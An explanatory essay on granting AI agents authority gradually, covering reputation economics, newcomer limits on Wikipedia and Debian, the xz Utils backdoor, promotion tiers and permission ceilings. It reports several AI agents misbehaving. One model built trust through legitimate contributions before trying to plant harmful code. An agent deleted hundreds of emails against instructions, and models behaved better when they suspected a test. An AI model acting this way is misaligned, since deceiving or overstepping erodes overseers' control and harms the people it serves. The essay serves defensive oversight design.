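Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and $x$ is 20. With stakes of 1, betraying now is worth 20. If the stakes are about to double, waiting is worth $1+0.9\times 40=37$, so the partner behaves perfectly now and cheats later. If they are about to rise by 5%, waiting is worth 19.9, so the partner reveals itself now. It does so only if the stakes grow by less than about 5.6% per period. At 5%, raising the stakes from 1% of their full level to 100% takes about 95 periods, which is much slower than the pace most people would consider cautious.

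A good record is therefore not always evidence that a partner is trustworthy. Hua and Watson give a numerical example in which 38% of partners are trustworthy and two outcomes are possible. In one, every untrustworthy partner betrays in the first period. In the other, none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30, so the owner learns nothing from 29 periods of good behaviour about which kind of partner they have.

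Going slowly is still better than having to choose between full trust and none. In the model, if those were the owner's only options and trustworthy partners were rare enough, there would be no cooperation.

Stakes can also be too small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. Both players do well in this game if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The players could choose how to divide the money at stake between the two rounds. Pairs earned most when the first round carried roughly a third of the total, as in an earlier experiment that set the split at random. Players who could choose moved towards that split, and did better with it than players who had it imposed on them. When the first round is worth almost nothing, a cheat gives up almost nothing by cooperating, so cooperation reveals little.

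The theory applies only when a partner gains from betrayal, prefers a gain today to one next month, and loses the relationship if it cheats. The owner must also see the betrayal when it happens. Most of the failures this scheme targets don't meet these conditions. An agent that mistakes production for staging will do so whenever the situation comes up, regardless of what it stands to gain. Small stakes still help because each mistake does less damage, and how fast to raise the stakes depends on what the agent has shown it knows.

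The theory does apply to an agent with a harmful goal of its own. Such an agent might care as much about next year as about today ($\delta=1$). With $x=20$, under the formula, it would betray now only if the stakes were about to fall by at least 5%. As long as the owner keeps extending its permissions, the agent does better to wait. In the model, a partner this patient would never betray, because cooperation forever would be worth more than any theft, but a real agent can expect its owner to replace it. A track record on small tasks is weak protection against this agent, and an authority ceiling is much stronger.

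### Newcomers that can be copied or reset

In each of these cases, the person on probation is the same individual throughout and remembers earlier weeks. In New South Wales, before the 2007 rule, drivers' crash rate halved between the first and fourth quarters of their first year, according to Moore and Morris. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions starts each one without experience of the environment. If its error rate started at 2%, it would still be 2% after 90 days, and the review that the learning agent needed for only 22 days would have to continue.

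Probation would still do some good, because it would block mistakes and the owner can learn from the logs even if the agent can't. The owner can also give the agent written notes about the system. But then much of the improvement is in the notes, and a wrong entry will mislead every later session. A new model that inherits the notes has the facts, like a doctor who has read a predecessor's handover, but nobody has yet seen how it uses them.

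A probation record is harder to interpret when it comes from several copies of an agent. The agent in the 90-day example takes 176 irreversible actions in 22 days. Ten copies working in the same system would take that many in a little over two days, and so could appear to complete probation quickly. But copies with the same instructions may all share a false belief about a volume, whereas new drivers would differ in their habits and blind spots. The copies' record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than its length suggests, unless they have faced different situations.

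Copying does help when something goes wrong. If one of ten copies deletes a live table because it misread a setting, the owner has reason to restrict the other nine that afternoon, whereas one driver's crash is little evidence about the next driver. This works only if the owner knows which agents are copies, and it fails if an agent can drop its record and return under a new account, as people in open online communities can.

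## Newcomer privileges in software projects and online communities

Wikipedia's editors know almost nothing about the people who open new accounts, and someone they block can return under another name within minutes. Software projects that accept work from strangers have the same problem. Many of them withhold some privileges from newcomers, and their experience shows the drawbacks of such limits and how people evade them.

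### What newcomers cannot do

| System | What a newcomer needs | What they can then do | Can others undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Create articles, move pages, upload files | Yes, usually easily |
| Wikipedia, extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Edit articles under stronger protection | Yes |
| Discourse, trust level 3 | Enough activity in the last 100 days | Rename topics, hide newcomers' posts by flagging them as spam | Yes |
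| Debian | A sponsor at first, then formal permission | Upload software packages | Not fully, once people install them |
| GitHub | A maintainer's approval | Run automated jobs on a project | No |

Wikipedia promotes accounts automatically at the first two thresholds, according to its user access levels page. Administrators can also grant the higher status by hand, according to its rough guide to extended confirmed protection. Even people without an account can edit most pages. Almost all the actions Wikipedia withholds from newcomers are reversible, because other editors can restore an earlier version or delete a page, so the limits mainly save volunteers cleanup work.

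Discourse is software for running online forums. New members start at trust level 0, though in a new forum the first 50 start at level 1 to encourage growth (Discourse, 2018). After a two-week grace period, members can lose level 3 if they become less active. The powers that come with level 3 are also reversible.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, is stricter because its packages run on other people's computers. It can replace a bad package but can't undo what the package has already done there. A newcomer needs a full developer to check and upload their work. A full developer can later let them upload particular packages themselves, much as hospitals trust junior doctors task by task. Those who become full developers can upload any package.

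GitHub, a site where programmers share code, comes closest to separating reversible from irreversible actions. A stranger can propose a change to a public project at any time, and the proposal doesn't alter the project until a maintainer accepts it. But many projects automatically test each proposal by running the stranger's code, and nobody can recover the computing time a run has used or any data it has sent elsewhere. After people abused these automatic tests, GitHub (2021) began requiring a maintainer to approve them for first-time contributors.

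A project can require approval for workflow runs only from people who are new to GitHub, as Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows from first-time contributors* shows, or from all outsiders. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially careful when reviewing changes to the files that control the runs. GitHub has also required approval for runs started by Copilot, its own coding agent. The weakness of a rule for first-time contributors is that one accepted spelling correction may be enough to exempt someone from it.

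### Wikipedia's trial of a stricter rule

Until 14 September 2017, anyone with an account could publish a new article on the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia then restricted this to autoconfirmed accounts for a six-month trial. Newcomers who tried to create an article saw a page offering a practice area, suggested tasks, or a form for writing a draft, which volunteers would review before publication. In Wikipedia's *Post-trial Research Report*, the analyst Morten Warncke-Wang compared the trial's first two months with earlier years. The trial had no control group, so other changes at the time could have affected the results.

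The restriction reduced low-quality pages. Administrators deleted fewer articles per day, and a model trained to detect spam, vandalism and personal attacks flagged a smaller share of new articles. The quality of the other new articles did not change. Kudpung (2018) reports in *ACTRIAL wrap-up* that reviewers saw many more inappropriate pages once the trial ended. Kudpung supported the restriction, but this increase is useful evidence that it had worked.

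Newcomers did not leave in noticeable numbers. About 5,000 people a day still opened accounts, and the same share of them as before went on to edit. In their fifth week, 3.3% of new accounts were still editing, up from 2.8% in earlier years, though the share had already been rising. Among people who wrote drafts, that share fell from 5.2% to 4.6%. But this group now included people who would previously have published directly, and Warncke-Wang found no significant change after allowing for that.

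Much of the work moved to draft review, where newcomers submitted 137 drafts a day, compared with an expected 53.9, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*. The queue grew faster than reviewers could clear it, and only about 1.2% of pages that began as drafts became articles. infoDOCKET (2014) reported earlier research which found that steering newcomers towards drafts seemed to reduce the number of successful articles they wrote, presumably because of such queues. The trial did not significantly slow Wikipedia's overall growth, but that measure could hide a loss among newcomers.

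Editors voted to make the rule permanent in April 2018, with 88.8% in favour, according to The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's newspaper. An owner who makes a new agent submit its changes as drafts can expect a similar result, with fewer bad changes going live but more for somebody to review.

A broader barrier did much more harm in other communities. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. In a typical wiki, edits that others later reversed fell from 44 to 10 a week, but those that nobody reversed fell from 617 to 409. The wiki lost about six acceptable edits for each bad one it avoided. People who already had accounts also edited less, apparently because newcomers' edits had given them something to respond to.

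The difference is probably that Wikipedia withheld one power and left newcomers plenty to do, while these wikis put a barrier in front of everything. Preventing one bad edit isn't worth losing six good ones when anyone can undo the bad one with a click. But it would be worth holding up six routine clean-ups to prevent an action that would destroy a database.

### Why honest newcomers pay for returning cheats

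Wikipedia's restrictions also apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some burden of this kind is unavoidable when anyone can get a new identity for free.

In their model, players meet at random in pairs, round after round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but not who is behind it. The argument then runs as follows:

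1. If players must keep their names, others can punish a cheat in the next round, so everyone does better by cooperating.
2. If names are free, a cheat can gain an extra 1 and return in the next round as a newcomer, escaping punishment.
3. Cheating is then unprofitable only if newcomers do worse than players with good records, by enough to cancel the gain.
4. Players could try to spare honest newcomers by distrusting them only after a round in which someone had cheated. But in a large group, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so the distrust would never end.
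5. Since nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, both have to pay.

The most efficient payment is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time and for newcomers to put up with it. The pair then earns 1 between them instead of 2. If a share $\alpha$ of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff per round is about

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

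where 1 would be full cooperation. With a tenth of players leaving each round, the loss is about 5%, and with a fifth it is about 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen.

They also show that starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient than making them pay established players, because both sides gain less when stakes are low. This counts against probation for agents, since delaying a task benefits nobody. A supplier could instead pay for the review of its agent's first weeks, or deposit money against damage. But their model covers only how to deter cheating. Probation also reveals whether an agent is competent, which a fee would not do.

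A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out an honest person with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community. A trusted intermediary would issue it, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell which pseudonym belonged to whom. Newcomers could then start with full trust, because a cheat couldn't start again under a new name. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that the usual problem is disposable identities, not anonymity, and suggest issuing pseudonyms at in-person gatherings.

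### What counts as the same agent

An agent can return under a new account, but its owner can also keep the account and replace the model behind it, which may take only a change of settings. The account then keeps the record it built up under the old model. People do something similar when they buy established accounts. An opinion piece in the Press Herald put the price of a verified social media account from 2009 at about \$900.

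If every combination of model, instructions, tools and memory counts as a separate identity, an agent might always be a newcomer, because its memory can change in every session. Treating the owner as the identity instead would let a model installed that morning start with its company's good record.

The two purposes of an identity need different answers. Responsibility for damage should stay with the person or company that runs the agent, because they have something to lose and can't easily replace themselves. Evidence of competence should belong to the set-up that did the work. If a company changes the model behind an agent that has deleted 200 test databases safely, the company is still liable for the next deletion, but the new model has not yet deleted anything. (How large a change should restart probation is a question for the next section.)

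GitHub assigned responsibility similarly in 2021, when it began acting against the account behind an abusive run instead of the project that received it. Disposable identities matter most in open settings like this, because a company that controls its own agents' accounts can refuse to issue new ones.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a compression program that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful changes. The following spring, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control. They were probably fakes created for the purpose, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online. In June 2022, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer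 already".

By the end of that year Jia Tan had become a maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). They later took over releases and the project's website. In February 2024 they inserted a backdoor, hidden code that would have given an attacker access to other people's computers. A Microsoft developer found the backdoor by chance in late March while investigating a performance problem. It had reached only test versions of major Linux systems, and no one is known to have used it.

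Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Przymus and Durieux found in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) that only eight of Jia Tan's changes to xz Utils were malicious. Most of the contributions were documentation and translation, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny.

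This record was good evidence of competence. If a careless contributor breaks something in 5% of patches, the chance that they would submit 100 patches without breaking anything is about 0.6%, so a clean run of that length nearly rules out carelessness. It does not rule out a patient attacker, who has good reason to behave well until the stakes are high, like the cheats in the theory of starting small.

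A long-serving volunteer can even be more likely than a newcomer to be an attacker. In an invented example, one newcomer in 10,000 is an attacker who will stay for two years if necessary, while only one honest newcomer in 100 stays that long. About one in 100 of those still there after two years is then an attacker. Most long-serving volunteers are honest, but the example shows why persistence is weak evidence of good intent. Przymus and Durieux found that even in hindsight, much of Jia Tan's behaviour looked like that of an enthusiastic volunteer.

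Participants in a 2025 government meeting on software security stressed the importance of knowing who develops a program, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). A verified name would have made Jia Tan easier to hold responsible, but it would not have revealed the plan. Requiring a second person to check every release, even one from a trusted author, would have addressed the danger more directly, although a reviewer might have missed such carefully hidden code.

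An agent's track record is likewise weak evidence about its goals. If the agent turns out to be untrustworthy, someone may have to recheck all its past work, just as Collin had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's contributions.

### Time, volume and peer judgement

A waiting period is the easiest requirement to enforce, but it is also one of the easiest to evade. People can open accounts months before they need them or buy old ones, and waiting is no burden to an agent. In Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), an editor proposed raising the wait from 30 days to 90. A longer wait would slow down someone who had just lost an account but not someone with several in reserve. For an agent, a waiting period helps only if the agent is working during it and others have a chance to notice its mistakes.

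Performing many actions takes people some effort but takes software very little. The ten edits Wikipedia requires can include changes to the editor's own profile page, so they may not show whether the person can write an article. At 1,000 tool calls a day, the agent in the 90-day example would pass a threshold of 500 actions in half a day. If only irreversible actions counted, it would need about 63 days. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that people cannot build a reputation from work they did not do.

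Wikipedia requires both a minimum number of edits and a waiting period, so a program that makes 500 edits in an hour still has to wait 30 days. The wait gives other editors time to notice what the program is doing, but neither requirement guarantees that anyone has looked at its edits.

Peer judgement is better suited to assessing quality. Debian's sponsors, for example, examine a newcomer's work before uploading it. But peers can be tired, under pressure or have few alternatives. Collin knew Jia Tan's work well and needed the help, and the accounts pressing him to share control made it look as though the community agreed. Where votes or likes count, people can also create extra accounts to praise their own work.

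An owner could therefore count only an agent's actions on the relevant kind of resource, and only once mistakes have had time to appear. Someone who understands the resource should then choose and examine a sample of those actions. If the agent or its supplier chose the sample, it could consist entirely of work like Jia Tan's translations.

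## When to relax friction and when to restore it

A sample of an agent's past work shows how often it was wrong about one kind of action. The owner still has to decide how large the sample must be, who may lift a limit based on it, and what should bring the limit back.

### Two schemes for promotion

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a four-tier scheme in which every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

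| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---:|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, and people check only afterwards |

The score covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of it; safety, consistency and compliance 20% each; and efficiency 15%. To move up, the agent must stay five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window. It moves down as soon as its score reaches the bottom of its own tier. A low safety score or a detected prompt injection also moves it down at once, whatever its overall score.

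Fifty actions is very few. At 1,000 tool calls a day, eight of them irreversible, the agent in the 90-day example would fill the window in a twentieth of a day. There is a 67% chance that none of those 50 actions would be irreversible.

Averaging can also hide a single serious failure. If each measure is the percentage of the 50 actions that passed, one disastrous deletion would lower accuracy and safety from 100 to 98 and the total to 99.1, which is still in the top tier. The separate safety limit would catch the deletion only if the owner had set that limit above 98.

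*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own tier. The agent first watches, then drafts in a sandbox, then proposes outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. An agent can be promoted only if this rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the owner has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too far or its inputs look too unfamiliar, and it needs a new authorisation to regain the tier.

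As written, the requirement to improve would never let an agent that needs no corrections be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving can also meet the requirement by luck. If its true correction rate is a constant 10% and each window holds 50 outputs, it will appear to have improved about 43% of the time. The limit on the correction rate is therefore a better test than the trend.

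Neither scheme comes with evidence that it reduces harm. AWS reports no results. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model scored another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods, but the pilot did not test whether the tiers prevented damage.

### How long a clean record has to be

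*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) concedes that its own promotion rule, ten clean approvals, was a choice with no calculation behind it, and then supplies the calculation. If an agent's error rate is $e$, the chance of $n$ actions without an error is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that a clean record cannot rule out with 95% confidence is therefore the solution of

$$(1-e)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which is about}\quad e=\frac{3}{n}.$$

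If an agent has taken n actions without an error, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at roughly 3/n. The exact bound is 26% after ten actions and 5.8% after fifty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

In the 90-day example, human review is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 0.44%. The table shows how long an error-free record the agent would need to establish that its rate is below this threshold, and how the required length changes with the loss from a mistake.

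| Loss from one mistake | Review threshold | Clean irreversible actions needed | Time at eight a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| \$500 (with a tested snapshot) | 4.4% | 68 | 9 days |
| \$5,000 | 0.44% | 675 | 84 days |
| \$50,000 | 0.044% | 6,750 | 2.3 years |

A window of 50 actions falls short of all three, even if every action was irreversible. The actions also have to be of the relevant kind, so an agent that deletes one volume a month would take 56 years to reach 675 deletions.

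A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about an even chance of completing 675 actions without a mistake. An owner can allow one mistake, but the agent then needs about 1,070 actions, or 133 days, to pass.

The record should count every action the agent proposed, including those a reviewer refused. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean run of approved actions may be evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. With the reviewer in the 90-day example, even the agent that never learns has a one-in-four chance of completing 675 approved actions without harm. Its owner might then remove the reviewer who made that clean record possible.

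The 95% standard is a convention, and meeting it can cost more than it is worth. Reviewing every irreversible action for 84 days costs \$13,440. Less evidence is enough if the owner can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose the owner knows that the agent either learns as in the example or keeps making mistakes at a 2% rate, with even odds. If it makes no mistakes from day 22 to day 44, the chance that it isn't learning falls to about 4%. But an agent stuck at 1%, more than twice the threshold, would also make no mistakes in those 22 days about 17% of the time, and an owner who had ruled out that possibility from the start would not notice.

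Even an agent that meets the threshold will do some damage. At an error rate of 0.44% and eight irreversible actions a day, it makes about 13 mistakes a year. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of dangerous abilities, where recorded failures describe single attempts but deployment allows many.

### A promotion procedure

For most irreversible actions, live experience alone will not justify a promotion within a reasonable time. Smaller losses or other evidence have to make up the difference. A workable procedure would run as follows:

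1. The owner chooses one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as deleting stock tables, and estimates what a mistake would cost after recovery. That loss sets the error rate the agent has to beat.
2. The owner collects every proposal of that kind since the last significant change to the agent or the system. The window is however long this takes.
3. The owner adds the results of rehearsals, scored forecasts and work in shadow operation, but gives them less weight where the test differs from the real system.
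4. Someone who looks after the resource, and who neither built nor sold the agent, examines the refused proposals and a random sample of the others.
5. That person decides, records the reasons and eases the limit by one step, for example from approval to a delay with an alert.

With a fresh copy of the stock table, the threshold was 4.0%, so the agent needs 75 clean deletions. Suppose it has made 15 on the live system and rehearsed 60 on a copy. If the owner counts each rehearsal as half a live deletion, the total is 45, and the agent needs 30 more live deletions or 60 more rehearsals. The discount is the owner's judgement, and writing it down lets others challenge it.

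A person should make the final decision to lift a limit on permanent actions, since doing so is rarely urgent. Software should be able to restore a limit without waiting for approval because the need is often urgent.

### Restoring friction after sudden and gradual declines

Designers widely agree that authority should rise slowly and fall quickly. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), for example, an agent must complete a minimum number of review cycles before it is promoted, but a verified incident demotes it automatically. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, November 2026) measures how one such rule, TRAP, behaves in a simulation.

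At each interval, TRAP combines the agent's trust $T$, stability $S$ and risk $R$, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

$$g=0.5\,T+0.3\,S-0.2\,R.$$

Five boundaries, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the score into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. The rule then works like this:

- If readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, authority drops immediately to the level that the new score supports.
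- If readiness stays at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
- Otherwise authority stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 simulated histories in which the agent's condition got worse and stayed poor until the end of a 20-interval period. They compared it with a symmetric rule, which waits for three readings in a row before raising or lowering the agent's authority. They then spread the same decline over more intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of 20, in which the agent held more authority than its readiness supported.

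| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP responded immediately to sudden declines in readiness but almost never to gradual ones, because it reacts to how fast readiness falls, not how low it is. For example, if the readiness of an agent at level 3 starts at 0.60 and drops by 0.09 five times, it ends at 0.15, which supports only level 0. The agent still stays at level 3 because no single drop exceeds 0.10.

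The simulation used invented signals and no real agent, so the averages may not carry over to real systems. The flaw follows from the rule itself and would affect any scheme that reacts only to sudden drops. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger for low readiness but have not tested it. AWS's scheme already has one. It moves an agent down a tier when the agent's score gets too low, but the score is an average over 50 actions, so it takes time to fall.

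TRAP can also give different levels of authority to agents in the same condition. In one case, two agents had identical trust, stability and risk, but one stayed at level 0 and the other at level 3 because their histories differed. An owner therefore can't infer an agent's current reliability from its level.

Gradual declines in reliability are plausible for agents because their notes go out of date as the system changes. Spot checks on irreversible actions would reveal these declines too late. Suppose the agent in the 90-day example is working independently when its error rate drifts back to 2%. A reviewer who checks one irreversible action in ten and catches 90% of mistakes would take 69 days on average to find a mistake. Meanwhile, unchecked mistakes would do damage about once a week. The agent makes over a hundred reversible calls for each irreversible one, so an increase in wrong forecasts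 or undone changes among the reversible calls would probably show up sooner.

A mistaken irreversible action should immediately restore friction for that kind of action. But requiring another 675 clean actions after every mistake would be too strict, because an agent with an error rate of 0.2%, less than half the threshold, would spend about three quarters of its time on probation. The length of the new probation should depend on the cause of the mistake. If the agent misread a setting and the platform now checks that setting itself, a short probation is enough. An unexplained mistake justifies requiring the full 675 clean actions again.

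Demotion must also apply to actions that are already waiting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose trading limit shrinks after it queues an order but before the order goes out. Software that treats the order as already approved will execute it under authority the agent no longer has. The same could happen to a deletion during a 48-hour delay, so the platform should recheck the agent's permissions just before deleting anything.

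### A ceiling that performance cannot raise

Agents often produce the evidence of their own reliability, such as completed tasks and passed tests. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that such evidence can reasonably decide how much of a permitted range an agent may use, but must never extend the range. When users grant authority, they fix a ceiling $B$, the set of effects that the agent may ever cause under that grant. The system can later propose a different set, $P^{\text{prop}}$, but a monitor outside the agent allows only

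$$P=P^{\text{prop}}\cap B,$$

the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. If the ceiling covers web domains and test databases, a proposal to allow deleting test databases and storage volumes yields permission for the test databases only. The system can reduce authority at any time and can expand it when the evidence meets conditions in the grant. Only a new grant from the user can change $B$.

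Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent then cannot cause any protected effect outside the ceiling. The proof assumes that the monitor detects every such effect, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that the monitor never underestimates a request's effects. The last assumption is hard to meet. In the Prisma case, a monitor that classified the command as a harmless comparison would have let it wipe the database.

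A ceiling matters most against an agent that behaves well in order to gain access, as the attacker did in the xz case. AI models can do this too, at least in simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model's malicious actions included trying to get harmful code accepted into an outside software project by first making legitimate contributions to build trust. Requiring a longer clean record would not have protected that project. The model took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

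Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, since a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. An owner can start from the worst loss they could tolerate, because the review threshold already accounts for average losses.

### Changes that make a permission out of date

A grant in Zhang and Zhang's model also lists the changes that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's authority has not grown. Zhang and Zhang distinguish six kinds of change, which can overlap.

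| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent | A new model, instruction, skill or lasting memory | Test the agent again |
| What it can do | A new tool or credential | Work out what it can now affect, then narrow its access or ask for a new grant |
| Who does the work | The agent creates a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent only what its part of the task requires |
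| The task or its phase | Work moves from testing to deployment | Require explicit permission for the new phase |
| What it trusts | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track the source and review high-impact actions |
| What enforces the limits | Someone alters the sandbox or approval rules | Block actions until someone outside the agent's control approves the change |

Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often these changes lead to harm. They warn against cancelling permission after every change, because many updates are harmless.

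Because a new model version changes what controls the agent, the old model's record becomes more useful as a set of test cases than as a score. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce that turn again with simulated tools. Software flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of the new model's runs and 73 of the old one's. But the new model searched for credentials more often, which is the behaviour that led to the PocketOS deletion, and an owner who looked only at the total would have missed that increase.

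An owner can replay the agent's logged irreversible actions in the same way and restore friction wherever the new model does worse. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting coding agents when replayed tests or live results cross a limit, for example after a model upgrade.

An agent should face extra friction when it first uses a new tool, and the tool can also make the agent's existing permissions more dangerous. Reading customer records is fairly safe for an agent that cannot send anything out. If the owner adds an email tool, the agent could leak those records, so the owner has to reconsider the permission to read them.

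An agent's move from testing to production is easy to miss because the agent itself may not change. AWS's scheme retests an agent whenever someone changes its instructions, configuration or tools, and blocks the new version if it makes even one unauthorised call in an adversarial test. Moving an unchanged agent to a live database would not trigger that check. The owner can make sure the move is noticed by issuing credentials that work only in staging, so that entering production requires new credentials and a new probation.

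### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox after it had handled a test inbox well for weeks. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

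According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's earlier conversation to make room, and lost her instruction in the process. She was less sure whether other instructions had played a part. She had tried to remove every line telling the agent to be proactive but thought she might have missed one.

If she is right about the compression, moving to the real inbox also removed the only thing enforcing the approval rule. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the test inbox as small. Testing there had never shown whether the rule would survive compression, and more weeks of the same test would not have helped. Filling the test inbox until the software had to compress the conversation might have exposed the problem.

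The agent apologised and said it had saved a rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. This is a weak repair because it still relies on the agent to read and obey the rule. An email account that blocked deletions without Yue's confirmation would have protected her messages regardless of what the agent remembered.

### Records earned under observation

In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. An agent may therefore have a clean test record partly because it thought it was being checked.

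How much this weakens the evidence depends on which tests the agent recognises. If it recognises a random 10% and behaves well in those, 675 clean tests count as about 608. If it recognises every planted dummy volume, its good behaviour with them is no evidence of how it would treat a real volume when unobserved. An owner can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say so when it recognises one.

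Whether an agent recognizes a test matters more for overreach than for honest mistakes, although an agent that suspects a test may check its beliefs more carefully. But OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, so a mistake in a sandbox can make an agent look worse than it would be in real use.

Realistic tests reduce the problem, and an owner can measure how realistic they are. OpenAI showed a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Checks hidden in live work should be even harder to recognise.

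### Whether copies may share a record

Ten copies of an agent could complete 675 irreversible actions in under nine days. But because copies share the same blind spots, those actions amount in the worst case to only about 68 separate situations, which leaves an error rate as high as 4.4% plausible, rather than 0.44%. Copies can reasonably share a record if they have the same model, instructions, tools and memory, and if the owner counts each distinct situation only once. Once their memories differ, each copy should build its own record. A serious mistake by one should still restrict them all until someone knows the cause.

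Sub-agents need a stricter rule, because an agent may create one with a different model or different instructions. Zhang and Zhang argue that a sub-agent isn't entitled to do everything its parent may do just because the parent had permission to create it. AWS gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. A sub-agent on probation therefore can't delete a volume just because a trusted agent asked it to, and a restricted agent can't avoid its limits by passing the job to a trusted one.
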